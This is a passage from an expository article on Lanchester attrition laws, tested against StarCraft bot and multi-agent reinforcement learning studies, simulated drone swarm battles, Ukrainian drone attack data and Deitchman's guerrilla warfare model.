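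High accuracy is only weak evidence for a particular order. The linear and square laws predict different winners only when the smaller army's advantage in quality lies between the ratio of numbers and its square. For example, if one army is 20% larger, they disagree only when the smaller army's units are between 1.2 and 1.44 times as effective. Most randomly chosen pairs of armies fall outside that range, so any order between 1 and 2 predicts them correctly. Stanescu and colleagues did not publish the accuracy of neighbouring orders, so 1.5 or 1.6 may be almost as accurate.

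The shared script also removes any difference in skill between the commanders, so the order of 1.56 describes only fights in which both sides follow the same simple instructions. Better control could raise a side's effectiveness without changing the order, or it could change the order, for example by helping units find their next target faster.

### Deciding when to fight

Stanescu and colleagues also tested the rule in complete games by putting it into the StarCraft-playing program UAlbertaBot. UAlbertaBot builds only zealots, which are basic hand-to-hand fighters, and attacks early. It normally simulates each fight beforehand, then attacks if the simulation ends in a win and retreats otherwise. The researchers replaced the simulation with the Lanchester rule and played 200 games against each of six programs from the 2014 competition for StarCraft programs.

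The bot won 60.8% of its games with simulation, 63.9% with the Lanchester rule and 69.7% with effectiveness values learned from 500 battles against each opponent. Each version played 1,200 games, so chance would typically move the gap between two versions' win rates by almost two points. The 3.1-point gain from replacing the simulation could therefore be luck, but the further 5.8-point gain from learning probably is not.

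Most of the gain from learning came against MooseBot, where the win rate rose from 69% to 93%. The average gain against the other five opponents was about two points. The bot did worst against IceBot, winning only 23.5% of its games even with learned values. IceBot defends with bunkers that hold up to four soldiers. A bunker's strength depends on how many soldiers are inside, which the attacker cannot see, and on whether workers are repairing it.

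Even so, choosing fights well raised the win rate from 60.8% to 69.7%, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.5, or adds about 68 Elo points. In the ratio form with r = 1, a player would need about 50% more resources for the same improvement. UAlbertaBot improved by avoiding more of the battles it would have lost. Its units fought no better in each battle, so this kind of skill does not appear in any unit's damage rate.

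### Fights between professional players

Uriarte and Ontañón (2016), in *Combat Models for RTS Games*, tested the square law on fights between human players. (RTS stands for real-time strategy, StarCraft's genre.) They took 600 recorded games between professionals and kept 6,066 fights that ended with one army destroyed. The average fight involved 9.4 units and lasted about seven seconds.

Their model defines effectiveness as the average damage rate of a side's units divided by the average hit points of the enemy's units. Side A then wins if

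(A's damage rate × A's hit points) × A² > (B's damage rate × B's hit points) × B²

where the damage rates and hit points are averages per unit. The model also includes a target-selection policy, which is a list of the types of unit that players prefer to kill first. It has no effect on the predicted winner, but it determines which units the model leaves alive. The best list came from the order in which the professionals actually killed things.

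The square-law model named the winner in 94.1% of fights. Its rivals came close:

| Model | How it works | Winners predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Square law with target selection | Damage output falls as units die | 94.1% |
| Sustained damage | Each army keeps its full damage output until the end | 93.6% |
| Decreasing damage | Armies kill one unit at a time | 93.6% |
| Lifetime damage 2 | Adds up damage rate × square root of hit points | 92.1% |
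| Lifetime damage | Adds up damage rate × hit points | 90.4% |

Some of these models are equivalent to Lanchester's laws. The lifetime-damage model adds up the effectiveness of the individual units, so for identical units it is the linear law. The sustained-damage model calculates how long each army would take to destroy the other by dividing the enemy's total hit points by the army's own total damage rate, and the faster army wins. Rearranging that condition gives the square law. The sustained-damage model therefore predicts the same winner as the square law whenever all the units can attack each other, and the half-point gap between them must come almost entirely from how they treat flying units, which some ground units cannot shoot.

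In the table, the linear law is wrong in about 9.6% of the 6,066 fights and the square law in about 5.9%. That is good evidence that the order in professional fights is well above 1, but it does not distinguish 1.56 from 2, because Uriarte and Ontañón did not include the 1.56 rule in the comparison.

SparCraft did worse than any of these models. On the 4,558 fights it could simulate, it correctly predicted the winner in 85% to 88%, depending on which script the units followed. The square-law model, which does not simulate unit behaviour, reached 94.5%. Uriarte and Ontañón suggested that SparCraft's scripts do not control units the way people do.

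The set of fights probably makes all of these models look better than they are. Players who see that they are losing usually try to escape, so fights to the death are often ones where escape was impossible, and these are likely to be lopsided.

When Uriarte and Ontañón estimated each unit's damage rate from the recorded fights, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.7%. Stanescu and colleagues had learned separate values for each opponent, but Uriarte and Ontañón pooled hundreds of games between different people, which averaged out differences in how players controlled their units that learning might have captured.

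A model that predicts winners accurately also won't necessarily help a program play well. Uriarte and Ontañón built each model into a program that searched ahead for good moves, and played 100 games with each against StarCraft's built-in opponent. The program won 75% of its games with the decreasing-damage model, 68% with the square law and 60% with sustained damage. The difference between 75% and 68% could be chance. The program almost never lost, because most of the games it didn't win ran out of time. A hand-tuned script won 98% of its games.

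### Outnumbered marines

Neither of these prediction studies set a skilled side against an unskilled one, because both armies in SparCraft followed the same script and both players in the recorded games were professionals. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of fights in which the two sides differ in skill and often in numbers. The fights take place in the sequel, StarCraft II, and are meant as a benchmark for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

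A separate program, called an agent, controls each unit on the learning side. An agent can see other units up to a distance of nine from its own and shoot enemies up to a distance of six. The agents may share information during training, but in testing each must act only on what it has seen itself. They earn rewards for damage, kills and, above all, winning. The game's built-in AI, a hand-written script, controls the enemy army and orders it to attack at the start. A fight that runs out of time counts as a defeat for the agents.

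Three of the 14 maps set marines against a larger number of identical marines. Since the units are the same, any advantage in effectiveness must come from how the agents use them. The table shows the advantage the smaller side needs to break even, which is the ratio of numbers raised to the power n, next to the 2019 win rates.

| Marines, agents against script | Break-even ratio at n = 1 | At n = 1.56 | At n = 2 | Simple focus-fire program | Best trained agents, 2019 |
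|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 6 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 0% | 70% |
| 10 against 11 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.21 | 12% | 97% |
| 27 against 30 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 0% | 49% |

If both sides were equally effective and n = 1.56, the larger side would win all three fights and keep about 2.5 of its 6 marines, 3 of its 11 and 9 of its 30. The trained agents instead won most of the fights on the first two maps and about half on the third. If n = 1.56 holds for these fights, the agents were more than 1.33 times as effective as the script with five marines and about 1.18 times as effective with 27.

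This order may not apply to marines, because Stanescu and colleagues fitted it to the original game, with armies that included hand-to-hand fighters. Marines all shoot from a distance and can usually find a target quickly, so an order closer to 2 seems more likely. That would make the agents' achievement larger. With an order of 2, they would have needed to be at least 1.44 times as effective on the smallest map.

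The break-even ratio also predicts a map's difficulty poorly. Ten marines against 11 and 27 against 30 require almost the same advantage, but the agents won 97% of battles on the first map and 49% on the second, presumably because coordinating 27 agents is much harder than coordinating ten. Lanchester's laws treat effectiveness as a property of each unit, but here it depended on how many units had to work together.

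Training as a team made a large difference. QMIX, the best method overall, combines the agents' separate estimates of how good their actions are into one team estimate during training. Agents that learned independently, with the same kind of individual estimates but no team estimate, won 49% of the fights on the smallest map, 34% on the middle one and none on the largest.

### Results in 2026

The map with 10 marines against 11 was already considered easy in 2019, and newer work concentrates on harder maps. Jo, Lee and Han (2026), in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a new method on six maps, including 5 marines against 6 and 27 against 30. The method won 73.4% of fights on average, compared with 43.9% for QMIX. They tabulated only the average, which does not show how much the win rate improved on each marine map.

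Progress on the other maps was large. In 2019, QMIX won 1% to 3% of its fights on three of the six maps. Even if the new method won every fight on the remaining three, it must have averaged at least about 47% on the harder three to reach its overall average. On one of these harder maps, where six hydralisks (units that shoot) face eight zealots, it won nearly 70%. QMIX itself averaged only about 32% on the six maps in 2019, so about 12 points of the improvement must come from better settings or different training rather than new methods.

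Jo and colleagues' method keeps track of the second-best and third-best joint actions, in case one of them later turns out to be best. On the hydralisk map, the agents first learned to survive by moving away. As training continued, they spent more of their time shooting and won more often. The agents had to agree during training on which alternative to try. When each agent chose for itself, the average win rate fell from 73.4% to 46.2%, almost back to QMIX's level.

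### Where the extra effectiveness comes from

The simplest tactic is focused fire, in which the whole team shoots one enemy until it dies and then moves on to the next. This helps because a wounded enemy does full damage until it dies.

Suppose five marines focus their fire and six enemies spread theirs evenly. The five kill each enemy in a fifth of the time a single marine would need, so the six deal enough damage to kill (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/5 = 4.2 marines before the last of them dies. Because that damage is spread evenly, all five marines survive, each with 16% of his health left. If the six also focus their fire, they win.

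Focused fire was not enough in practice. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a simple program that always sent the whole team after the nearest enemy. Although it could see the entire map, which the trained agents could not, it won 0% of 1,000 fights with 5 marines against 6. The built-in AI's fire was probably more concentrated than in the calculation. The simple program could also waste shots on overkill, dealing more damage than an enemy had hit points left. Avoiding overkill requires the marines to divide their fire at the right moment, so perfect concentration is not the best tactic.

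Another tactic is kiting, in which ranged units retreat from chasing enemies and turn to fire whenever they are far enough away. On one map, three stalkers, which are ranged units, face five zealots, which are especially effective against them. At n = 1.56, the stalkers would need 2.2 times the zealots' effectiveness just to offset being outnumbered. Samvelyan and colleagues regarded kiting as the only way to win. The focus-fire program won 0% of its games, and the best trained agents won 91%. Kiting hardly changes the damage the stalkers deal but reduces the damage the zealots deal, which works just as well because the break-even condition depends on the ratio α/β. Kiting also takes memory, since agents that could not use earlier observations had trouble learning it.

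Terrain can change the attrition order. On another map, six zealots face 24 zerglings, which are small hand-to-hand fighters, near a narrow passage. In the open, with n = 1.56, each zealot would need to be 8.7 times as effective as a zergling for an even fight. If the zealots block the passage, only a few zerglings can attack at once, as in Lanchester's account of ancient battles. The order then falls towards 1, at which each zealot needs to be only 4 times as effective. This was one of the hardest maps in 2019, when the best agents won 1% of their battles.

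### Local superiority

Another possibility on the marine maps is to fight the enemy in parts. As in MacKay's example of the greens and reds, a divided army is weaker than the same army together whenever n is greater than 1. With n = 1.56 and equal effectiveness, five marines have a strength of 5^1.56, or about 12.3, and six have about 16.4. If the six arrive in two groups of three, their combined strength is 2 × 3^1.56, or about 11.1, and the five win with about one marine left.

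The smaller side need not split its enemy into equal groups. Five marines beat six if they first catch two of them alone, because 2^1.56 + 4^1.56 is about 11.6, which is less than 5^1.56, about 12.3. Catching one alone is not enough. Ten marines would also have to isolate two of their 11 enemies, and 27 would have to isolate four of 30 and would then win only very narrowly. The smaller side can therefore make up the whole difference in numbers by manoeuvre alone.

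In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured whether trained agents do this. They used the map with 5 marines against 6 in SMAX, a simulator modelled on the StarCraft challenge. They counted how often there were at least as many attacking agents as enemies in range, considering only moments when at least one agent was attacking and at least one enemy was in range.

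Their training method rewards agents for exploring unfamiliar situations, but only as long as this does not hurt the team's results. They compared it with two versions of a standard method that adds a fixed bonus for exploration. The return in the table is the team's total reward, rescaled for the task.

| Training steps | Attackers at least equal in number, new method | Standard method | Return, new method | Standard method |
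|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 75% | 28–33% | 0.23 | 0.20–0.23 |
| 10 million | 67% | 25–31% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 15 million | 80% | 27% | 0.61 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 million | 80% | 22–30% | 0.80 | 0.30–0.31 |

After 20 million steps, the new method won 60% of its fights. In recordings, its marines formed a compact group, which drew a few enemies forward and attacked while it outnumbered them. Under the standard method, the marines often attacked separately and died early. The 60% cannot be compared with the 70% from 2019 because the simulators differ.

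The measure favours the winner, because few enemies remain towards the end of a winning fight and the attackers easily match them in number. A high score can therefore be a result of winning as well as a cause. The early figures suggest that winning does not fully explain the high scores. After 5 million steps, the new method already scored 75%, but its return was no better than the standard method's. The agents learned to avoid being outnumbered locally long before they learned to win, so local parity cannot have been sufficient for winning. The measure also counts equal numbers as a success, although in the calculation above the advantage comes from outnumbering the enemy.

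### The limits of a scripted opponent

All the win rates against the built-in AI measure skill relative to one script. The agents train on many thousands of fights against it and can learn its particular mistakes. If a script always advances, agents can draw its units forward a few at a time. A thinking opponent would keep its six marines together, and the smaller side would then need to be the full 1.33 times as effective. An agent's advantage of 1.33 over this script might disappear against an opponent that had trained as long.

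Some evidence suggests that the built-in opponents are weak. In the original StarCraft, Uriarte and Ontañón's hand-tuned script beat the built-in AI in 98% of games without any learning. Jo and colleagues also tested their method on a version of the challenge with a mixture of scripted opponents, and it still did better than the other learning methods. Its lead is therefore less likely to depend on the quirks of a single script, though every enemy was still scripted.

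Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a fairer opponent. They trained agents to fly fighter aircraft in a two-dimensional simulator, then tested the agents from the last stage of training against those from the stage before. The older agents had 400 cannon rounds and 8 rockets per aircraft, while the newer agents had 200 and 5. The newer agents still did better, and their share of wins rose slightly as the teams grew from two aircraft each to five.

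Selmonaj and colleagues found it hard to identify the cause of the rise. They suggested that losing one of two aircraft leaves a team in much more danger than losing one of five. The rise also fits Stanescu and colleagues' model of chance better than the ratio form, in which enlarging both sides in the same proportion changes nothing. But the rise was small, and the mix of aircraft changed with team size. Extra ammunition is also a weak substitute for numbers, because it matters only to an aircraft that would otherwise run out. Both teams always had the same number of aircraft, so the experiment gives no estimate of the break-even ratio between skill and numbers.

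## Simulated drone swarms

Simulations of drone swarms can vary each side's numbers as well as its weapons. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated battles between a red swarm attacking a base and a blue swarm defending it. They looked for a formula that gives the number of defenders needed.

The red drones fly towards the base in a loose group and steer away from any blue drone within 6 arbitrary distance units. The blue drones fly straight at the middle of the red swarm. Each drone shoots at the nearest enemy. Its chance of a kill at each moment depends on its firing rate and falls smoothly with distance. The defence fails if any attacker survives.

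### Many battles on one curve

Sixteen quantities describe such a battle, including the numbers of drones, weapon ranges, firing rates, the settings that govern flight, and the share of attackers that survives. Nobody could test every combination, so Clark and colleagues used dimensional analysis. The result of a battle cannot depend on whether distance is measured in metres or feet, so a weapon's range can matter only relative to some other distance, such as the enemy's range. The Buckingham π theorem reduces a relation among k quantities that involve D physical dimensions to one among k − D quantities without units. The dimensions here are mass, length and time, so the 16 quantities become 13, and the share of attackers that survives depends on the other 12.

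The theorem does not determine how those 12 combine. Clark and colleagues guessed, for example, that only the ratio of the two firing rates matters, and battles with different firing rates but the same ratio gave nearly identical results. The guess could have failed if a drone's firing rate also mattered relative to the time the drone takes to fly past an enemy.

They varied the defenders from 30 to 400 and the attackers from 50 to 100, along with the firing rates and ranges. That makes about 5,000 combinations, and they averaged the results of five random starting layouts for each. With everything else fixed, the share of attackers that survive is close to 1 when there are few defenders and drops towards 0 as defenders are added. Changing the weapons or the number of attackers moves the drop but hardly alters its shape. They fitted each curve with

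share surviving = ½ [1 − tanh(log(D/E))]

where D is the number of defenders and E is the attackers' effective number, chosen separately for each curve. When they plotted survival against D/E, all the curves fell on top of one another.

With a natural logarithm, the right-hand side simplifies to E²/(E² + D²). This is the ratio form with a decisiveness of 2, except that it gives the share of attackers that survive instead of a chance of winning. The 2 is not a finding, because the formula has no adjustable steepness and Clark and colleagues say that other falling curves would have served as well. The formula probably falls too slowly, since it leaves 20% of the attackers alive at D = 2E, the number of defenders that Clark and colleagues say stops the attack.

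### The exponent of 0.6

The main result is a formula for the effective number:

E = K × A × (λa/λd)^0.6

Here A is the number of attackers, λa and λd are the attackers' and defenders' firing rates, and K depends on the weapon ranges. Doubling the number of attackers doubles their effective number. Firing rate has diminishing returns, so attackers that fire twice as fast have only 1.5 times the effective number, and they would have to fire about 3.2 times as fast to double it.

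In the general Lanchester law, two sides break even when B₀/A₀ = (α/β)^(1/n). In the drone formula, the number of defenders needed per attacker is proportional to (λa/λd)^0.6. If firing rate represents fighting effectiveness, then 1/n = 0.6 and the attrition order n is about 1.67. The exponent would be 1 under the linear law and 0.5 under the square law.

An order of 1.67 is close to the 1.56 that Stanescu and colleagues fitted to StarCraft battles, and the difference may be due only to rounding. Clark and colleagues give the exponent as approximately 0.6, without error bounds. Any exponent from 0.55 to 0.65 would round to 0.6, and that range corresponds to orders from 1.54 to 1.82.

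The drones' targeting rule may explain why the order is between 1 and 2. Each drone always has a target, its nearest enemy, as the square law assumes. But when the enemy swarm is larger, the nearest enemy is likely to be closer, so each drone kills faster, which moves the battle towards the linear law. At an order of 1.67, doubling the enemy's numbers raises each drone's rate of killing by about 26%.

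The match with StarCraft may still be an accident, since two numbers picked at random between 1 and 2 lie within 0.11 of each other about a fifth of the time. The StarCraft armies fought to the death under one shared script, while the two swarms follow different rules and the red one is trying to get past the other. The drone simulations covered only a twofold range of attacker numbers and an eightfold range of firing-rate ratios. Clark and colleagues do not claim a universal law and say that their exponents are specific to their models.

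### How avoidance helps the attackers

In one sample battle, 40 red drones met 40 blue drones with the same speed, range and firing rate. Red destroyed every blue drone and then the base, although either of Lanchester's laws would predict a draw. The two sides' behaviour towards the enemy differed only in that red drones avoided enemy drones and blue did not. As the swarms met, the red drones spread out and flew around the blue ones, which ended up chasing them.

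In the fitted formula, K is about 0.83 when both sides have equal ranges and firing rates, so the defence needs about 1.65 drones for each attacker. With equal numbers, its drones would have to fire about 2.3 times as fast as the attackers. Avoidance does not account for all of this disadvantage, because the defence is also required to let no attacker through.

### Critical weapon range

K falls as the defenders' range grows. As long as the defenders' range is at least about 0.6 times the attackers',

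K ≈ 5e^(−1.8 × Rd/Ra)

where Rd and Ra are the defenders' and attackers' ranges. When the ranges are about equal, 10% more range reduces the number of defenders needed by about 16%. The defenders would have to fire 35% faster to get the same saving.

The formula fails at shorter ranges, where K depends only on the defenders' range and rises so steeply that the attackers' effective number becomes 10 to 100 times as large. Elsewhere, Clark and colleagues put the rise at a factor of 100 to 1,000. Defenders must have what they call a critical weapon range before their numbers help much. The weapons themselves have no threshold, since their kill rate declines smoothly with distance.

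Clark and colleagues suspect that the jump is due to the distance at which attackers start to avoid defenders, and their weapon formula supports this. At that distance, 6 units, a defender with a range of 6 kills at 32% of its maximum rate, compared with 13% for a range of 4 and 0.3% for a range of 2. Cutting the range from 6 to 2 therefore reduces the kill rate at that distance by a factor of more than 100, which would multiply the effective number by about 17 under the 0.6 power. The attackers do not stay exactly 6 units away, so this only roughly explains the jump.

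The size of the jump is uncertain. Countering fifty attackers whose effective number rose even tenfold would usually take more than the 400 defenders that Clark and colleagues simulated, so the largest values must come from extrapolating curves that had barely begun to fall.

### A choice between two drones

To show how a planner could use the formula, Clark and colleagues described a base facing 50 attackers with a firing rate of 1 and a range of 6. The planner can buy a drone that fires fast or one that shoots far. They left the prices as symbols and did not give the answer, but it takes only a short calculation.

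| | Fast-firing drone | Long-range drone |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | 2 | 1 |
| Range | 4 | 6 |
| K | 1.51 | 0.83 |
| Attackers' effective number | 50 | 41 |
| Defenders needed | about 99 | about 83 |

The long-range drone is the better purchase unless it costs more than 1.2 times as much as the fast-firing one. The estimate for the fast-firing drone is less reliable, because its range is only two-thirds of the attackers', near the point where the formula stops working. Neither drone comes close to letting the defence win with equal numbers, although the fast-firing one shoots twice as fast as the attackers and the long-range one matches their range and firing rate.

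### Chasing scattered attackers

Clark and colleagues also simulated attackers that do not shoot but scatter in random directions. A defender kills any attacker that comes within its range. The defenders always catch every attacker eventually, so the simulation measures success by how long they take. A central program repeatedly assigns the nearest free defender to each attacker, starting with the attackers that have flown farthest.

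In this scenario, doubling the number of attackers lengthens the chase by only about 19% when the swarm is below a certain size, because one defender can pick off several attackers on its way, but doubles the time above that size. This break point is proportional to the number of defenders to the power 3/2, so twice as many defenders can handle about 2.8 times as many attackers before they become saturated. In the same team's simulation of a battle between armed swarms, twice as many defenders could handle only twice as many attackers, so the value of numbers depended on the task.

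Oddly, one term of the fitted formula implies that defenders finish the chase sooner if they take longer to reach full speed. Clark and colleagues do not explain why.

The StarCraft battles did not show whether better control changes the exponent on numbers, but the chase suggests that it might. With the standard program, the number of defenders needed grows roughly as the number of attackers to the power 2/3. When Clark and colleagues used an optimiser to plan the defenders' paths, the power was closer to 1/3. At that power, eight times as many attackers would require twice as many defenders instead of four times as many, so the benefit of skill would grow with the size of the battle.

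They call this result preliminary, and the two powers measure slightly different things. The 2/3 comes from the break point in the time taken, while the 1/3 comes from counting the drones the optimiser used to minimise the total distance flown, a goal that itself favours using few drones.

### Ghost herding

Path planning also matters when the attackers shoot back. Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, looked for the flight paths that give a defended target the best chance of survival. The attackers again avoid the defenders. This helped the attackers in the battle of 40 against 40, but here it also gives the defenders a way to win, because they can turn attackers aside without hitting them.

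Optimising over battles in which drones die at random takes too much computation when there are hundreds of drones, so Walton and colleagues tried three approximations that track each drone's probability of being alive. In the uncoupled model, this probability affects only shooting, so attackers keep avoiding a defender that is almost certainly dead. In the weighted model, a drone's influence on the movement of others is proportional to its probability of being alive. In the threshold model, a drone loses all influence once that probability falls to 50%.

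The optimiser exploited the flaw in the uncoupled model by using dead defenders to steer the attackers away, a tactic Walton and colleagues call ghost herding. They then replayed the planned paths in 200 random battles between 200 defenders and 2,066 attackers with identical weapons. The weighted and threshold models came close to the results of these battles, while the uncoupled model greatly overestimated the target's chance of survival.

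To see how much this changes a planner's estimate, they set 50 attackers against 1 to 70 defenders and found the smallest number of defenders that made losing the target almost impossible.

| Model | Defenders needed, attackers have 10% more range | Defenders needed, defenders have 10% more range |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 21 | 21 |
| Weighted | 52 | 37 |
| Threshold | 65 | 30 |

The uncoupled model requires 21 defending drones whichever side has the better weapon, a clear sign that its defenders win by herding rather than shooting. Against the stronger attackers, a planner who relied on it would send fewer than half the drones that either of the other models requires.

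The weighted and threshold models also disagree on the minimum number of defenders, by 13 in one case and 7 in the other, and neither is consistently more cautious. Walton and colleagues compared the models with random battles at four points, two where both predicted failure and two where both predicted success. The predictions held, but these checks could not show which model's minimum is right.

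Against 50 attackers, 30 to 37 defenders are enough if they have 10% more range, so a small edge in weapons and good planning together offset a considerable disadvantage in numbers. Clark and colleagues' formula applies to defenders that simply fly at the middle of the swarm. With equal firing rates, it gives about 97 defenders when the attackers have 10% more range and 69 when the defenders do. Planned paths would thus reduce the number of defenders needed by nearly half. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different weapon curves and definitions of success.

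The optimiser also had the advantage of a known, fixed rule for how attackers avoid defenders, which a real defender might lack. Defenders could not herd a swarm that ignored them. Some of the measured skill therefore comes from knowing how a predictable opponent will behave, as with the scripted armies in StarCraft.

### Records of real drone attacks

Nobody appears to have fitted a Lanchester law, or a scaling law like that of Clark and colleagues, to recorded drone combat, so the 0.6 exponent and the defender counts describe only simulations. Walton and colleagues acknowledge this about their own counts and do not present them as force requirements for any real engagement.

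Liang and Zhong note that analysts have already applied Lanchester models to the war in Ukraine, an obvious source of data, but these models treat whole armies. *Empirically Testing Predictions of an Attrition Warfare Model* (Turchin, 2023) registered predictions for the war in advance and warned that no authoritative source existed for the inputs. A more recent model by Warwick Powell counts an armoured vehicle as ten soldiers and a shell as a hundredth of a soldier, and leaves out surges in drone use. In *Formula developed by long-dead British polymath shows one side nearing defeat*, multipolaritypod used Powell's model to forecast a Ukrainian collapse.

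*Forecasting Russian Equipment Losses Using Time Series and Deep Learning Models* (2025) used WarSpotting, a public database of losses confirmed by photographs or videos. The database records what Russia lost but not what it had in the field, and calculating an attrition rate requires both.

The closest thing to a test comes from Russia's long-range Shahed drones, which fly to a target and explode. *UAV Saturation and Air Defense Adaptation* (Rázusová, 2026) analyses 907 attacks on Ukraine between September 2022 and April 2026, involving about 87,000 drones. It divides the attacks into four groups by size and uses regression and other standard statistical tests rather than an attrition law.

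| Average number of drones in the attack | Average share destroyed |
|---|---|
| 11 | 88% |
| 39 | 76% |
| 92 | 65% |
| 245 | 72% |

The share of drones that got past the guns and missiles rose with the size of the attack, but only up to a point. It was 12% in the smallest attacks and 28% in the largest. Starting from that 12%, the curve that Clark and colleagues fitted predicts that almost all the drones in the largest attacks would get through if the defence were the same size each time. Rázusová suggests that the biggest attacks lead Ukraine to commit more of its defences or to rely more on jamming. Attacks also grew over the years, while the defenders were learning and adding equipment.

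The destruction figures are also inconsistent over time. Only the 2024 and 2025 records list drones that failed to reach their targets without being shot down, for instance because of jamming, so a change in reporting probably explains some of the apparent fall in the destruction rate in those years. More importantly, the database does not record how many guns, missiles and interceptors met each attack, and without those numbers nobody can estimate a break-even ratio.

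## Deitchman's ambush model and the value of information and coordination

In the battles described so far, both sides could find their targets about equally well, but in an ambush only the hidden side can see its targets. Deitchman modelled this case in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962) to work out what advantage in numbers regular soldiers need to defeat guerrillas. In his model, the guerrillas use aimed fire, as in the square law, while the regulars can use only area fire, as in the linear law.

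### Hidden guerrillas and exposed regulars

Let G be the number of guerrillas and R the number of regulars:

dR/dt = −bG

dG/dt = −cRG

Here b is the guerrillas' fighting effectiveness, and c is the rate at which one regular kills guerrillas for each guerrilla in the area. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dR/dG = b/(cR), or cR dR = b dG. Integration then shows that cR²/2 − bG stays constant, so the guerrillas win if

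G₀ > cR₀²/(2b)

Suppose 1,000 regulars face guerrillas with b = 0.1. The guerrillas break even with 500 men if c is 0.0001 and with 100 if c is 0.00002.

The value of c depends largely on cover. MacKay observed that the strength of a force using area fire is inversely proportional to the area over which its enemy is spread. Suppose a regular would kill at the same rate as a guerrilla, 0.1, if he could see his target, but has to fire at random into one of H possible hiding places. Then c = 0.1/H, and the two values of c correspond to 1,000 and 5,000 hiding places.

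With 100 guerrillas in 5,000 places, one shot in 50 goes towards a guerrilla at the start, and the share falls as guerrillas die. This fall doubles the guerrillas' advantage in effectiveness from 50-fold to 100-fold, which is what a side outnumbered ten to one needs under the square law.

The regulars suffer heavy losses even when they win. With c = 0.0001 and 400 guerrillas, about 447 of the 1,000 regulars survive, compared with 917 if they could aim. The last guerrillas are also the hardest to find, so in the model G approaches zero but never reaches it, whereas a guerrilla victory takes a finite time.

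### What concealment does to the value of numbers

Deitchman's condition squares the regulars' numbers but not the guerrillas', even though the guerrillas use aimed fire, because whether a side's numbers are squared depends on what the enemy can see. The guerrillas already have all the targets they can shoot at, so extra regulars add firepower without speeding up their own side's losses. Extra guerrillas also add firepower, but they make the regulars' random shots more likely to hit someone.

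As under the linear law, the guerrillas therefore lose nothing by fighting in small groups, provided that each group has the same cover, but the regulars lose a great deal by dividing. If the 1,000 regulars occupy ten posts of 100 men, five guerrillas are a match for each post at c = 0.0001, so 50 are a match for all ten, compared with 500 for the undivided force. Averages are unreliable for predicting a fight between five men and 100, but the calculation helps to explain Deitchman's conclusion that guerrillas can beat a force with overall superiority in numbers and weapons. He thought that the regulars could win by choosing suitable weapons, countertactics and group sizes for each engagement, but he also concluded that the high ratios of regulars to guerrillas in recent successful campaigns would be extremely difficult to reduce.

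Concealment can help guerrillas far more than better shooting. Hidden guerrillas who become twice as effective need half as many men. Hiding among 5,000 places instead of standing in the open reduces the number they need from 1,000 to 100. To achieve the same reduction in the open, they would have to become 100 times as effective.

Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021), in *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*, gave a more modest account of the same equations. They considered regulars who know every guerrilla position but cannot tell which guerrillas are already dead, so that some of their fire falls on corpses. The number of places to shoot at is then the guerrillas' starting number, so c = k/G₀, where k is a regular's kill rate when he can aim. The guerrillas win if

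bG₀² > kR₀²/2

This is the square law, except that the regulars need twice the kill rate, or about 41% more men, to make up for not knowing which enemies are already dead. Any further cover reduces their kill rate by another factor.

The two conditions give the same result for any single battle and differ only in what happens when the guerrilla force grows. If a larger force has proportionally more cover, concealment multiplies its strength by a fixed factor and the square law still holds. If the terrain has a fixed number of hiding places, the guerrillas' strength grows only in proportion to their numbers, so the square law no longer applies to them. A wood or a village is closer to the second case.

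### Partial knowledge

Regulars usually know something about where the enemy is. Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, described a generalisation that he and MacKay had developed, in which the regulars have located a share m of the guerrillas. The same share of their fire is aimed, and the rest falls at random on the guerrillas' original positions:

dG/dt = −kR [m + (1 − m)G/G₀]

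When m = 1, this is the square law, and when m = 0, it is Deitchman's model with no cover beyond the guerrillas' original positions. Kress calculated how much the regulars must raise their kill rate to make up for not knowing where all the guerrillas are. They must raise it by over 65% if they have located 10% of the guerrillas, under 25% if they have located half, and under 8% if they have located 80%.

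Kress concluded that information is generally less valuable than firepower, because a small increase in the kill rate helps more than an equal proportional increase in the share of targets located. But the most that complete ignorance can cost in this version is a factor of two. Regulars who also do not know the positions have much more to gain. Kress gives a formula by Kaplan and colleagues that covers this case too. If p(G) is the chance that a shot finds a live guerrilla when G of them remain, the two sides break even when

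R₀² = (2b/k) × ∫ G/p(G) dG, integrated from 0 to G₀

The table applies the formula to 1,000 regulars who shoot as well as the guerrillas when they can aim.

| Share of guerrillas located | Guerrillas needed to match 1,000 regulars, positions known | Guerrillas needed, 5,000 hiding places |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 707 | 100 |
| 1% | 721 | 174 |
| 5% | 751 | 291 |
| 10% | 778 | 379 |
| 20% | 818 | 502 |
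| 50% | 903 | 741 |
| 80% | 965 | 908 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The more the regulars outnumber the guerrillas, the smaller the share they must locate. With 5,000 hiding places, they must locate about 7% to win with a three-to-one advantage and about 20% with a two-to-one advantage. A much larger force can therefore win with quite poor intelligence, but it still needs some.

The first intelligence helps the regulars most. Against 100 guerrillas in 5,000 places, locating 1% of them helps as much as multiplying the regulars' kill rate by 2.2, because unaimed fire hits almost nobody. Locating 20% instead of 10% raises the number of guerrillas needed from 379 to 502, while doubling the kill rate would raise it to about 574, which agrees with Kress's comparison. He noted that the choice between better intelligence and more firepower depends on their costs. Paying informers to locate a few more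 guerrillas may be much cheaper than doubling an army's firepower.

### Six tanks against thirty

Atkinson and colleagues illustrated the problem with an ambush in the 1982 Lebanon war. An Israeli battalion of 30 tanks was driving in single file towards the village of Ein-A-Tinna, which it believed to be empty. About six Syrian tanks opened fire as the first Israeli tank rounded a horseshoe bend. They hit that tank and then the two that took its place, and the battalion commander withdrew.

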